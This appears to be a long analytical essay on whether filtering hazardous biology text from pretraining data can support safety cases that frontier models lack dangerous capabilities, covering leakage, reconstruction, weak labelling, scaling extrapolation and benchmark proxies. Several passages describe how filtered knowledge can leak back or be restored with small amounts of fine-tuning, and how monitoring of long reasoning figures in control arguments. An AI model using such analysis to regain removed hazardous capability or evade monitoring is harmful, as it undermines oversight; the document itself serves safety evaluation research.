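Every filter misses some hazardous text, and the amount it misses grows with the training set. Suppose that hazardous text makes up 0.1% of a corpus and the filter catches 95% of that text. A small model trained on 36 billion tokens is then exposed to 1.8 million hazardous tokens. If the hazardous share stays the same, a frontier model trained on 36 trillion tokens is exposed to 1.8 billion. The larger model has a thousand times as much hazardous text to learn from, and it also learns more from each example.

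Rathi and Radford warn that this could lead to "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is a modest precedent. Its training documents were in English with an occasional French phrase, yet researchers could get it to produce basic French.

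To find out how much leakage matters, Rathi and Radford flipped a random fraction of their token classifier's decisions, which let some medical words through and blocked some harmless ones. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and by their formula, flipping one decision in ten raises that to about 19%. The compute slowdown followed a power law in the error rate, so the first few extra errors weakened the filter a lot, and further errors had little effect once the filter was already poor.

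Random flips imitate real leakage imperfectly. A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text every time, such as documents in a language it handles badly, and a model could learn that material thoroughly without learning the rest. The experiment also measures how much noise weakens a filter, not whether noise does more harm in larger models.

Roland and colleagues tested much heavier leakage in models with 800 million parameters. They labelled only half of the training data by subject. The filter had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so roughly 20 million tokens on each specialist subject went into training. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, the modular method.

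GRAM did better because it lets every module learn from unlabelled text. The researchers think that once labelled examples have specialised one module in, say, nuclear physics, most of what the network learns from unlabelled physics text also ends up in that module and disappears when the developer removes it. They have not tested this explanation directly, but *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a similar result for a related method in an artificial two-language experiment, where very little knowledge from undetected text ended up outside the removable parameters.

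Both experiments suggest that a filter's effect depends mostly on whether it catches the last few percent of hazardous text. Withholding half of the specialist text set the model back only as much as cutting 15% of the unfiltered model's training would have. A filter with 90% recall could therefore be much less than 90% as effective as a perfect one.

Larger models seem to need slightly fewer examples to catch up after filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of a web corpus and measured how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The number fell from 130,000 at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at about a billion, even though the larger unfiltered model had trained on nine times as much text as the smaller one. However, some of what a model learns from so few tokens may be how medical papers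 are written rather than medicine.

Filtering harder is the best response to the worry about leakage. When Rathi and Radford filtered harder by lowering their classifier's cut-off, the trade-off between medicine and other subjects improved in the larger models, because they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. But all the models did somewhat worse overall.

Stricter filtering relies on the model's ability to learn from little data, which is also what makes leakage dangerous. A model that can learn biology from the small amount left after filtering might also learn virology that way. Stricter filtering works as long as too little hazardous text remains for the model to use, and experiments at 521 million parameters can't show where that limit lies for a frontier model.

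Leakage might also take effect suddenly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how much knowledge models acquire from a mixed training set, both as the model grows and as the knowledge makes up a larger share of the text.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be worth doing even if scaling turned out to be U-shaped, because a model that lacks knowledge of the subject would have to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring systems more chances to detect that reasoning. Their argument is probably right, but it supports a control argument rather than an inability claim.

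### Reconstruction from permitted science

A filter could remove every hazardous document and still fail if the model can infer the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the relationship between training data and emergent capabilities as not fully understood.

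Both publications note that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow targets. *Open Technical Problems* includes niche scientific topics among the narrow targets. Reconstruction would explain this well, since a model can fill a narrow gap from neighbouring subjects. Unfortunately, most developers want a narrow gap, because it removes as little useful science as possible.

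Maiwald and colleagues restored part of their protein model's lost ability without using any viral proteins, which is some evidence that models can partly reconstruct what a filter removes. Larger models can also learn from badly damaged text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added web documents with the words in random order to a training set. The shuffled text hurt a 15-million-parameter model however much of it they added. But after enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled text than without it, at every amount except the largest. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". Token filtering leaves the harmless words of a hazardous passage in place, so a large model may learn something from the words around the gaps.

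The strongest counterargument is that a lot of dangerous knowledge consists of facts that someone had to discover by experiment, such as which of several plausible methods works. Reasoning can shorten the list of candidates, but it can't replace the experiment. The scaling studies also support this counterargument, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size up to 5 billion parameters. It should have narrowed if larger models were improving faster at reconstruction than at learning from the hazardous text.

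However, those studies mostly measured loss on existing text, where a model predicts each token without reasoning first. They therefore don't test whether a model can reconstruct filtered information through long reasoning, and the ability to reason at length is one of the biggest differences between frontier models and models with a billion parameters.

Scaling laws offer a more exact way to describe the disagreement. They usually include a constant for the irreducible error, which is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. For the forget domain, we can write

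L_u(C) = E_u + k × C^(−α)

L_f(C) = E_f + m × C^(−β)

where u stands for the unfiltered models, f for the filtered ones, and E for the irreducible error. As compute C grows, the gap in loss approaches E_f − E_u. If a large enough model can reconstruct everything that the filter removed, the two constants are equal and the gap eventually closes. If some of the knowledge is impossible to reconstruct, part of the gap is permanent. The compute slowdown can keep growing in both cases, so a growing slowdown doesn't show which is true.

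Small runs provide very poor estimates of these constants. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law several times to independent samples of 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. The researchers conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

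### Labels from weaker models

Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label documents and took their token labels from the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter Google model. They point out that more capable labelling models become harder to find as the trained model grows. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling.

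One experiment imitated this situation by using labels from a classifier based on a 13-million-parameter model to train one based on a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier outperformed its teacher when trained on token labels, but was consistently worse than its teacher when trained on document labels, which is discouraging for developers who filter whole documents.

Label quality may also matter more as models grow. Token filters that the researchers built from sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than those built from token labels, but the gap widened with model size in models of up to 521 million parameters.

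However, recognising a subject is much easier than mastering it. Rathi and Radford's final token classifier scored 0.894 on web text, on a scale that combines precision and recall, without having the expertise to give medical advice. A frontier developer can also use its previous model, which is likely to be excellent at judging whether a document is about virology. I find this argument convincing for text that is openly about the hazardous subject. The argument is weaker for text that builds a dangerous skill without mentioning it, because a labeller has to understand how people acquire the skill to spot such text.

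### Tests that small models fail anyway

If an unfiltered model scores 26% on a multiple-choice test with four options, even a perfect filter can lower its score by only one percentage point, to the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 questions, the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test couldn't reliably detect the filter's effect.

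A paired run can't show that a filter suppresses a skill if neither model has it. This floor effect is why Rathi and Radford gave exams only to their largest models. It also leaves unknown whether the filter works on the hardest tasks, which may well be the ones that limit a would-be attacker.

The usual remedy is to measure how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can change long before the model starts choosing that answer. Glarou and Jaggi did this with several medical tests. Document filtering raised the loss on the correct answers by 1.39 at 113 million parameters and by 1.27 at about a billion, with no clear trend in between. By this measure, the effect was visible even in the smallest model but did not grow with size. The compute slowdown could still be growing, because the same gap in loss represents more compute once the unfiltered model's progress slows.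 Whether filtering "gets more effective with scale" therefore depends on the measure.

Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy also helps more for some abilities than for others. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict which training data would give the best results in a larger one. On two programming tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for this, but the probability they gave the correct answer predicted the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, switching to probabilities made almost no difference. A developer can't easily know in advance whether the switch will help for a hazardous task.

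### Differences in the training recipe

A frontier model differs from a small proxy in more than size. The developer may use a different mix of data, repeat some of it, add synthetic text and train the model further after pretraining. Any of these could change the filter's effect.

Mohri and colleagues found that training on the same data repeatedly can reverse which dataset produces the better model. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five versions filtered to remove low-quality text rather than hazardous text. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long they trained it, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text after many passes through the data. They estimate that for a web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text might overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP,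 roughly 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Hazard filters may still work at that point. If large models benefit from text that small models can't use, an unfiltered model should still outperform a filtered one on the forget domain. But large models would also benefit more from the hazardous text that the filter missed, and repeating the data gives them several chances to learn it. Roland and colleagues' scaling experiments used a single pass through the data, so they didn't test the effect of repetition.

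Synthetic text written by an unfiltered model could reintroduce knowledge that the filter removed, because it may explain hazardous material in words that aren't on a keyword list. None of the three scaling studies tested this possibility.

Rathi and Radford did some training after pretraining. Before their models took the medical exams, they were instruction-tuned, which teaches a model to answer questions. Frontier developers go much further and use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This could teach a model skills that its pretraining data did not. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation that their modular method creates, and the same uncertainty applies to filters.

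A developer knows its own training recipe and can copy much of it in small runs. Outside researchers usually can't, so their results are weaker evidence about any particular frontier model.

### How well small runs predict larger ones

Developers routinely use small training runs to choose data, and researchers have measured how well this works. Their studies cover general data quality rather than hazard filters, but they test the same extrapolation from small models to larger ones.

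In *DataDecide*, the largest of these studies, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting curves across several sizes was more accurate for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

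An accuracy of 80% is useful, but the predictions covered only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the billion-parameter models used only about 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter models. For some benchmarks, using the probability of the correct answer gave predictions that were over 80% accurate even when the larger models used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller ones. Other tasks were hard to predict at any size. A frontier model uses at least 100,000 times as much compute as the models in the filtering studies.

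Training settings can also change which dataset performs better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on two versions of the same web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed their ranking. The researchers argue that each dataset has its own best settings, so comparing datasets under identical settings is less fair than it looks.

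Paired runs deliberately use identical settings, so if the filtered data would have suited a different learning rate, some of the measured effect comes from the settings. A filter that removes a few percent of the text probably makes little difference to the best learning rate. Rathi and Radford's filter affected most of the documents in their corpus, so the problem could be larger there.

Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Doing so raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and carefully tuned billion-parameter models to above 0.95 across 23 datasets. This is a good way to choose between filters, but a model trained at such a low rate learns very little, so its scores don't show what a normally trained model could do.

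In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues found that smaller models were more sensitive to the choice of settings. Only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. Poorly tuned small models could therefore distort the lower end of a filtering trend.

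Predicting abilities is harder than predicting loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped, got worse, fluctuated or showed no trend. They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better for a task. They acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

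The most serious difficulty for filtering is that loss may be a poor guide to ability when the training data changes. Models trained on the same data usually have roughly equal ability at equal loss, even when they differ in size or design. The 2026 study relies on this link but warns that it breaks when the data changes. It concludes that small experiments have limited power to predict how data choices will affect large models.

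Because a hazard filter changes the training data, the compute slowdown could make a filtered model seem more harmless than it is. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. But the filtered model has a much better grasp of language and general biology, so it would probably make better use of a medical textbook.

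### Why ranking is easier than predicting a level

To rank two filters, a developer only needs to know which one leaves the model with less hazardous ability. Many errors affect both predictions equally, so they don't change the ranking. Suppose small runs suggest that a frontier model will score 30% on a hazard test with filter A and 35% with filter B, but general progress raises both scores by 15 points, to 45% and 50%. Filter A is still the better choice, but if the capability threshold was 40%, the developer wrongly predicted that both models would be safe.

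Rankings mostly go wrong for two reasons. The difference between the datasets may be smaller than the noise between runs, which Magnusson and colleagues found could reach a standard deviation of 2 percentage points even at a billion parameters. Or the two curves may cross at a size nobody tested, as they did for Mohri and colleagues. Picking the wrong filter does little harm when the two are nearly equal, but a small error in estimating an absolute level can matter a great deal if the model is close to the threshold.

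Estimating how much a filter helps is harder than ranking filters but easier than predicting a model's level of hazardous capability. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, because it would reverse only if reading hazardous text made a model worse at the hazardous subject. The size is much less certain, because leakage and reconstruction specifically raise the filtered model's capability, and the resulting errors don't cancel when a developer compares that model with an unfiltered one.

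### Which problems small runs would reveal

Gradual leakage should be visible in small runs if researchers look for it. They could train models of several sizes with filters that let through 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the hazardous text, and find the leakage rate at which the filter loses half its effect for each size. If that rate falls steadily as the models grow, the effect could shrink at frontier size even with the same filter. Researchers could test weak labels the same way, using progressively weaker classifiers. Repetition and synthetic text are also easy to include in small runs.

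A sudden change would be much easier to miss. If models learn almost nothing from leaked text until its frequency passes some threshold, small runs could show no harm from leakage at any size tested, and a larger model could still learn the subject. This threshold may be predictable, because *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* describes a power-law relationship between model size and the frequency at which learning begins. Researchers could measure the threshold for hazardous subjects in small models and extrapolate it, which would be more informative than measuring average loss again.

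Small runs can reveal some forms of reconstruction, since steady improvement by the filtered models on the forget domain is itself a warning. They would reveal almost nothing about reconstruction through long reasoning, or about skills acquired through extensive reinforcement learning, because small models are too weak to do either well. The same is true of any task on which even the unfiltered models fail completely. In these cases, a lack of warning signs in small models is very weak evidence that a frontier model is safe, so researchers would need to test a filtered model that can already reason well.

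## Why a growing gap does not by itself show inability

The scaling studies measured how far a filtered model trails an unfiltered one of the same size, but an inability claim is about what the filtered model can do. The gap can grow with every increase in model size while the filtered model still gets steadily better at the subject the filter targets. Roland and colleagues note this caveat to their own scaling result, writing that in absolute terms "the bigger models are still better at the forgotten capabilities".

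### A wider gap and a better model

A falling compute ratio can obscure the filtered models' progress, because the ratio is a fraction of an unfiltered run whose compute is also growing. That compute rose about 10,000-fold between the smallest and largest models that Roland and colleagues trained. If the ratio was 0.65 at the smallest size and the filtered models made no progress on the removed subjects, it would have fallen to about 0.000065 at the largest size. If it fell only to 0.4, the gap would have widened considerably, but the compute needed to match the filtered model would still have risen about 6,000-fold.

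The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues followed this pattern. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%, but excludes zero. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

How much improvement gets past a filter also seems to depend on the task. In the two largest protein models, filtering lowered scores on viral fitness more than on viral protein stability. The researchers think that what a model learns from non-viral proteins may transfer better to some kinds of prediction than to others. A filter for language models could likewise hold back skills that depend on specific facts about a pathogen much better than those that depend on general biology.

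A constant gap is even less reassuring than a growing one. In *DETER*, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by about the same amount at every model size, so the filtered models improved with size about as much as the unfiltered models did.

For an inability claim, the most useful numbers from small proxy runs are the filtered models' own scores at each size. They also take less compute to collect than the gap, since they don't require training an unfiltered model for comparison. Published papers tend to emphasize the gap, which is reasonable when the question is whether filtering works but unhelpful for a safety case.

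### Converting a slowdown into an equivalent model

A compute slowdown can be turned into a statement about the filtered model's level. If a filtered model used training compute C and has a slowdown of S, its loss on the forget domain equals that of an unfiltered model with

equivalent compute = C / S

If C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the equivalent compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Rathi and Radford's 30-fold slowdown for document filtering, and about 7 × 10²² FLOP with their 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal. This is only an illustration, because both slowdowns come from far smaller models and are applied here unchanged.

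Several well-known models are close to the larger figure. In its dataset of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.8 × 10²⁵ for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The Nemotron estimate is the most reliable because it comes from the model's parameter count and the size of its training set. Epoch AI inferred the Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimates from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

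GPT-4 scored comfortably above the pass mark on questions from the US medical licensing exam when it came out in 2023. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on questions from the same exam. If equal loss meant equal ability, a document filter could therefore produce a model that fails the exam at 1.8 billion parameters and one that passes it at frontier scale, even if it caused the same slowdown at both scales and so was still working as well as before.

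The result for token removal is much more reassuring. An equivalent compute of 7 × 10²² FLOP is a little below 10²³, which Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes as roughly the scale of GPT-3. That model, released in 2020, could write fluently about medicine but made many mistakes. But the slowdown of 7,000 is the less well supported of the two slowdowns, and few developers are likely to start with token removal.

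### The break-even slowdown

Suppose unfiltered models reach the capability threshold when their training compute reaches T. A filtered model stays below the threshold as long as its equivalent compute is less than T, so the slowdown has to satisfy

S > C / T

The break-even slowdown is C / T, the ratio of the new model's compute to the compute at which the danger begins. The same filter can therefore be more than adequate for one threshold and useless for another. The table shows the break-even slowdown at three possible thresholds for a model with Grok 4's compute and one with ten times as much.

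| Threshold at the level of | T (FLOP) | Break-even slowdown at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Break-even slowdown at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24 | 240 |
| GPT-3 | about 10²³ | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help with biological weapons, though it did not measure the model crossing the threshold. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the model's compute speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over that range, the break-even slowdown for a model of Grok 4's size is between 2.5 and 10. A document filter that achieved a 30-fold slowdown on the relevant biology would reach three times the top of that range.

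In filters' favour, the slowdown needed today may be modest, because the first models to cause serious concern were not much smaller than the largest ones now known. But the required slowdown rises in proportion to compute. A model trained with ten times Grok 4's compute would require a 33-fold slowdown, so a 30-fold slowdown would fall just short. More developers will also face the problem. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

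### When the slowdown grows too

The obvious reply is that the slowdown also grows with compute, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Whether that is enough depends on how fast it grows. Suppose

S = a × C^b

where a and b are positive constants. Dividing C by this slowdown gives

equivalent compute = C^(1−b) / a

If b is less than 1, the equivalent compute still rises with C. With b at 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute makes both the slowdown and the equivalent compute ten times larger. The filtered model stays at the same level only if b equals 1, and it gets worse at the subject as it grows only if b is greater than 1.

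If α and β are the exponents at which loss falls for unfiltered and filtered models, then b = 1 − β/α. So b is below 1 whenever β is above zero, that is, whenever filtered models still improve on the forget domain as compute increases, as Rathi and Radford's did. The growing slowdown they found is therefore compatible with filtered models eventually crossing any fixed threshold.

The compute at which this happens follows from setting the equivalent compute equal to T:

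C = (a × T)^(1/(1−b))

The exponent has 1 − b in its denominator, so a small error in b can move the crossing point enormously. The published slowdowns don't support a useful estimate of b at frontier scale, so any value here is only an illustration.

If the slowdown is 30 at Grok 4's compute and the threshold is at the level of Claude Opus 4, the slowdown is nine times the break-even value. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the slowdown stays constant, that margin would be gone in about 1.4 years. It would last twice as long (about 2.7 years) if b is 0.5, and four times as long if b is 0.75. A growing slowdown is therefore valuable, but it delays the crossing rather than preventing it.

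### What the conversion leaves out

Two models with equal loss on a subject may be good at different things. Suppose a fifth of the words in a virology paper are specialist terms. A filtered frontier model might have a loss of 1.2 on the ordinary words and 6.0 on the specialist terms, for an average of 2.16. A much smaller unfiltered model might have a loss of 1.8 on the ordinary words and 3.6 on the specialist terms, which also averages 2.16. The conversion counts these models as equal, although the small one has learned more virology and the large one is better at almost everything else.

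The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the word-by-word results of Roland and colleagues. The conversion can therefore both overstate what a filtered model knows and understate what it can do. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical words from their test text, which should reduce this problem for their slowdowns.

The measured slowdown also depends on the test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) shows that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another along a regular curve, but that the curve depends on the training data, which a filter changes. A filtered model and its supposed equivalent could therefore match on published medical papers and differ widely on laboratory protocols. A safety case that quotes a single slowdown for "biology" leaves out this variation.

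A frontier model also reasons much better about whatever it does know. A filtered model might have GPT-4's knowledge of virology but a current model's ability to analyse data, write software and work through a problem for hours. If a user asked why an experiment had failed, GPT-4 might list some likely causes. The filtered model could start from the same list and use the user's measurements to rule out most of them. Calling the filtered model "GPT-4 level" would be badly misleading for tasks like this, though fairer for tasks that depend almost entirely on recalling obscure facts.

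A further difficulty is that T, the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the threshold, falls as developers find ways to get more ability from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that families of models can differ in how efficiently they use compute. In Epoch AI's tests of its estimation method, DeepSeek-V2 had benchmark scores typical of a model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though it was trained with only 1.0 × 10²⁴.

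Strictly speaking, the equivalent of a filtered model is an unfiltered one that the same developer would train today with compute C / S. Trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and current methods, that model would probably be much better than GPT-4. Reasoning models widen the difference because they use extra compute when answering, which is why Epoch AI does not infer their training compute from benchmark scores.

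A falling threshold can easily outweigh a growing slowdown. In the earlier example, a slowdown that grew with the square root of compute kept the model below the threshold for about 2.7 years. If better methods also cut T by two-thirds each year and left the slowdown unchanged, the margin would last only about 1.2 years. Even if the slowdown grew in proportion to compute, the margin would last only two years. The condition that b be at least 1 is enough only when T is constant.

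Developers can estimate T by retesting their own earlier unfiltered models with current elicitation methods to find the strongest one below the threshold and the weakest one above it. They would then have to adjust those models' compute for later improvements in pretraining. This gives a range for T, and a cautious safety case would use the bottom of it.

### What a delay is worth

A filter that only delays a capability can still be valuable. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier takes about 2.1 years to increase its compute 30-fold and 5.5 years to increase it 7,000-fold. These figures match the release dates fairly well, since GPT-4 came out a little over two years before Grok 4, and GPT-3 about five years before it. Keeping the most capable models two years behind in one dangerous subject would give governments and companies time to improve disease surveillance, vaccines and the screening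 of orders for synthetic DNA. Better methods shorten the delay but don't eliminate it.

Developers can also lose part of the delay by starting to filter late. In Rathi and Radford's tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. At the same growth rate, a tenfold smaller slowdown shortens the delay by about 1.4 years. Filtering only the last stages of training would mean processing much less text, but it would give up much of the benefit.

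A large relative increase in the fine-tuning needed can still be small in absolute terms. *DETER* combined document filtering with periodic training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. That is an impressive improvement, but the total was only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb, that much fine-tuning would take a single H100 chip about half a minute.

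The value of a delay also depends on what other models people can get. Maiwald and colleagues warn that models with public parameters might keep making the dual-use abilities of frontier models widely available within a few months of the frontier models' release. If one developer filters its model and another publishes a comparable unfiltered model, anyone determined to misuse the technology will choose the unfiltered one. The first developer's two-year delay then protects mainly against people who would not bother to switch.

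A developer could instead argue that a filtered model is safe to release because it knows no more about the hazardous subject than models that anyone can already download. Nemotron-4 340B is one such model, and its training compute is close to the equivalent compute in the example with a 30-fold slowdown. This can be a good argument about *added* risk, but it does not show inability, because the older model may already be able to help. Even as an argument about added risk, it fails if the new model's better reasoning makes the same knowledge more useful.

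## From test scores to the ability to cause harm

Even a perfect forecast of a filtered frontier model's test scores would not establish what a person could do with the model. Researchers who study hazard filters can't directly measure how much a model would help with a biological attack, so they use proxies. They measure medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge, exam answers instead of practical help, and loss instead of ability. They also mostly test models alone and from memory.

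### Medicine in place of weapons knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because small models learn enough of it for a filter's effect to be measurable. Glarou and Jaggi followed them in *DETER*, partly because biology is closely related to medicine, so they could check it for collateral damage. The choice assumes that a filter that works on medicine would work about equally well on weapons knowledge.

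It is fairly reasonable to expect filtering to limit a model's factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a subject consists of precise facts found in only a small part of the training text. They also tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and a prompt full of bad examples worked better on them than on the unfiltered models. A model doesn't need rare information to be rude or to go along with a request, so removing examples of such behaviour doesn't remove the ability.

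The assumption is weaker for practical skills. A medical exam might ask what a drug does, but someone trying to grow a pathogen has to obtain materials, follow a protocol, notice that a step has failed and work out why. Much of this is general laboratory competence, which a model can learn from text that no hazard filter would remove. This competence falls between the facts that filtering suppresses and the behaviour that it doesn't, and neither medical study measured it.

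Testing filters on medicine could also make them look worse than they would be on weapons knowledge. Common medical facts appear in thousands of places on the web, so a filter that misses 5% of the text leaves plenty to learn from. A hazardous detail might appear in only a few papers, and the same filter could easily remove them all, though it could also miss the one that matters. A result on medicine is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for weapons knowledge.

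### Exam questions in place of practical help

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to the real subject by using WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on topics such as dual-use virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them probably knows some of the background to more dangerous work.

The team trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and instructions. The strong filter removed every document flagged by the keyword list in both phases. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it passed flagged documents to the classifier, which restored some of them. An "extra weak" filter used the classifier in both phases with a much higher cut-off.

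A serious flaw of WMDP-Bio is that a model can answer many of the questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, scored 54.7% when given only the answer options, slightly more than the 52.8% that the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored when given the questions too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three larger models all got right from the options alone.

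They also used a cloze format, in which the model is never shown the options side by side. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This makes it much harder for the model to succeed by comparing the options.

The results in the table come from the paper and from EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats. The last column is the average score on four general tests.

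| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak | 0.9% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Only the cloze scores are near chance. In that format, the strong filter removed all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed 42% of the advantage and the weak filter removed half. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions left, so a score of 35% is well above what guessing would plausibly produce.

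The remaining ten points could come from real knowledge or from shortcuts that the screening missed. One of the team's failed experiments suggests that shortcuts matter. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, hoping that training on the false versions would make the filtered models even more ignorant, but scores often went up. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

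The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less exposure to exam questions. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap remained.

The researchers saw no overall loss of unrelated abilities, but small losses would be hard to detect in this data. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell by 16 points during its second training phase, so a seven-point change is very weak evidence about the filter's effect.

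A bigger limitation is that even the unfiltered model scored poorly. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored about 50% on the full benchmark, and in the cloze format it was just 11 points above chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scores 46% on cloze and 65% on the screened multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that a filter can suppress a modest amount of textbook knowledge, but not what the same filter would do to a model that would otherwise answer nearly every question correctly.

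Multiple-choice scores will probably also become harder to interpret as models improve. A frontier model that is good at eliminating wrong answers could raise a false alarm by scoring well while knowing little virology. It would be more dangerous if a model scored low but was still very good at troubleshooting experiments.

### Loss in place of ability

Most of the evidence that filters have a larger effect in larger models comes from loss, and *DETER* shows how misleading loss can be. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on highly medical documents, a method they call suppression.

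Two versions of this method were tested at 113 million parameters. In one, the ordinary and reversed steps shared a running record of past updates, which the training procedure uses to choose the next update; in the other, each kept its own. After pretraining, the shared version's loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than an unfiltered model's, while the separate version's was only 0.47 higher. Judged by loss, the shared version had learned far less about medicine, but restoring the two models took almost the same amount of fine-tuning, at 1.62 and 1.66 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone needed.

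A very high loss can therefore come from damage that a few training updates repair. This matters less for ordinary filtering, which doesn't push the model away from anything, but it is a good reason to distrust loss when comparing filters with other methods.

Loss can also hide dangerous knowledge, because it is an average over many tokens. Suppose the probability a model gives to a crucial number in a protocol rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. Its loss on that token falls by 6.9, but its average loss over a 5,000-token paper falls by only about 0.0014, which is too small a change to see on a chart of average loss.

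### Supplying the missing knowledge

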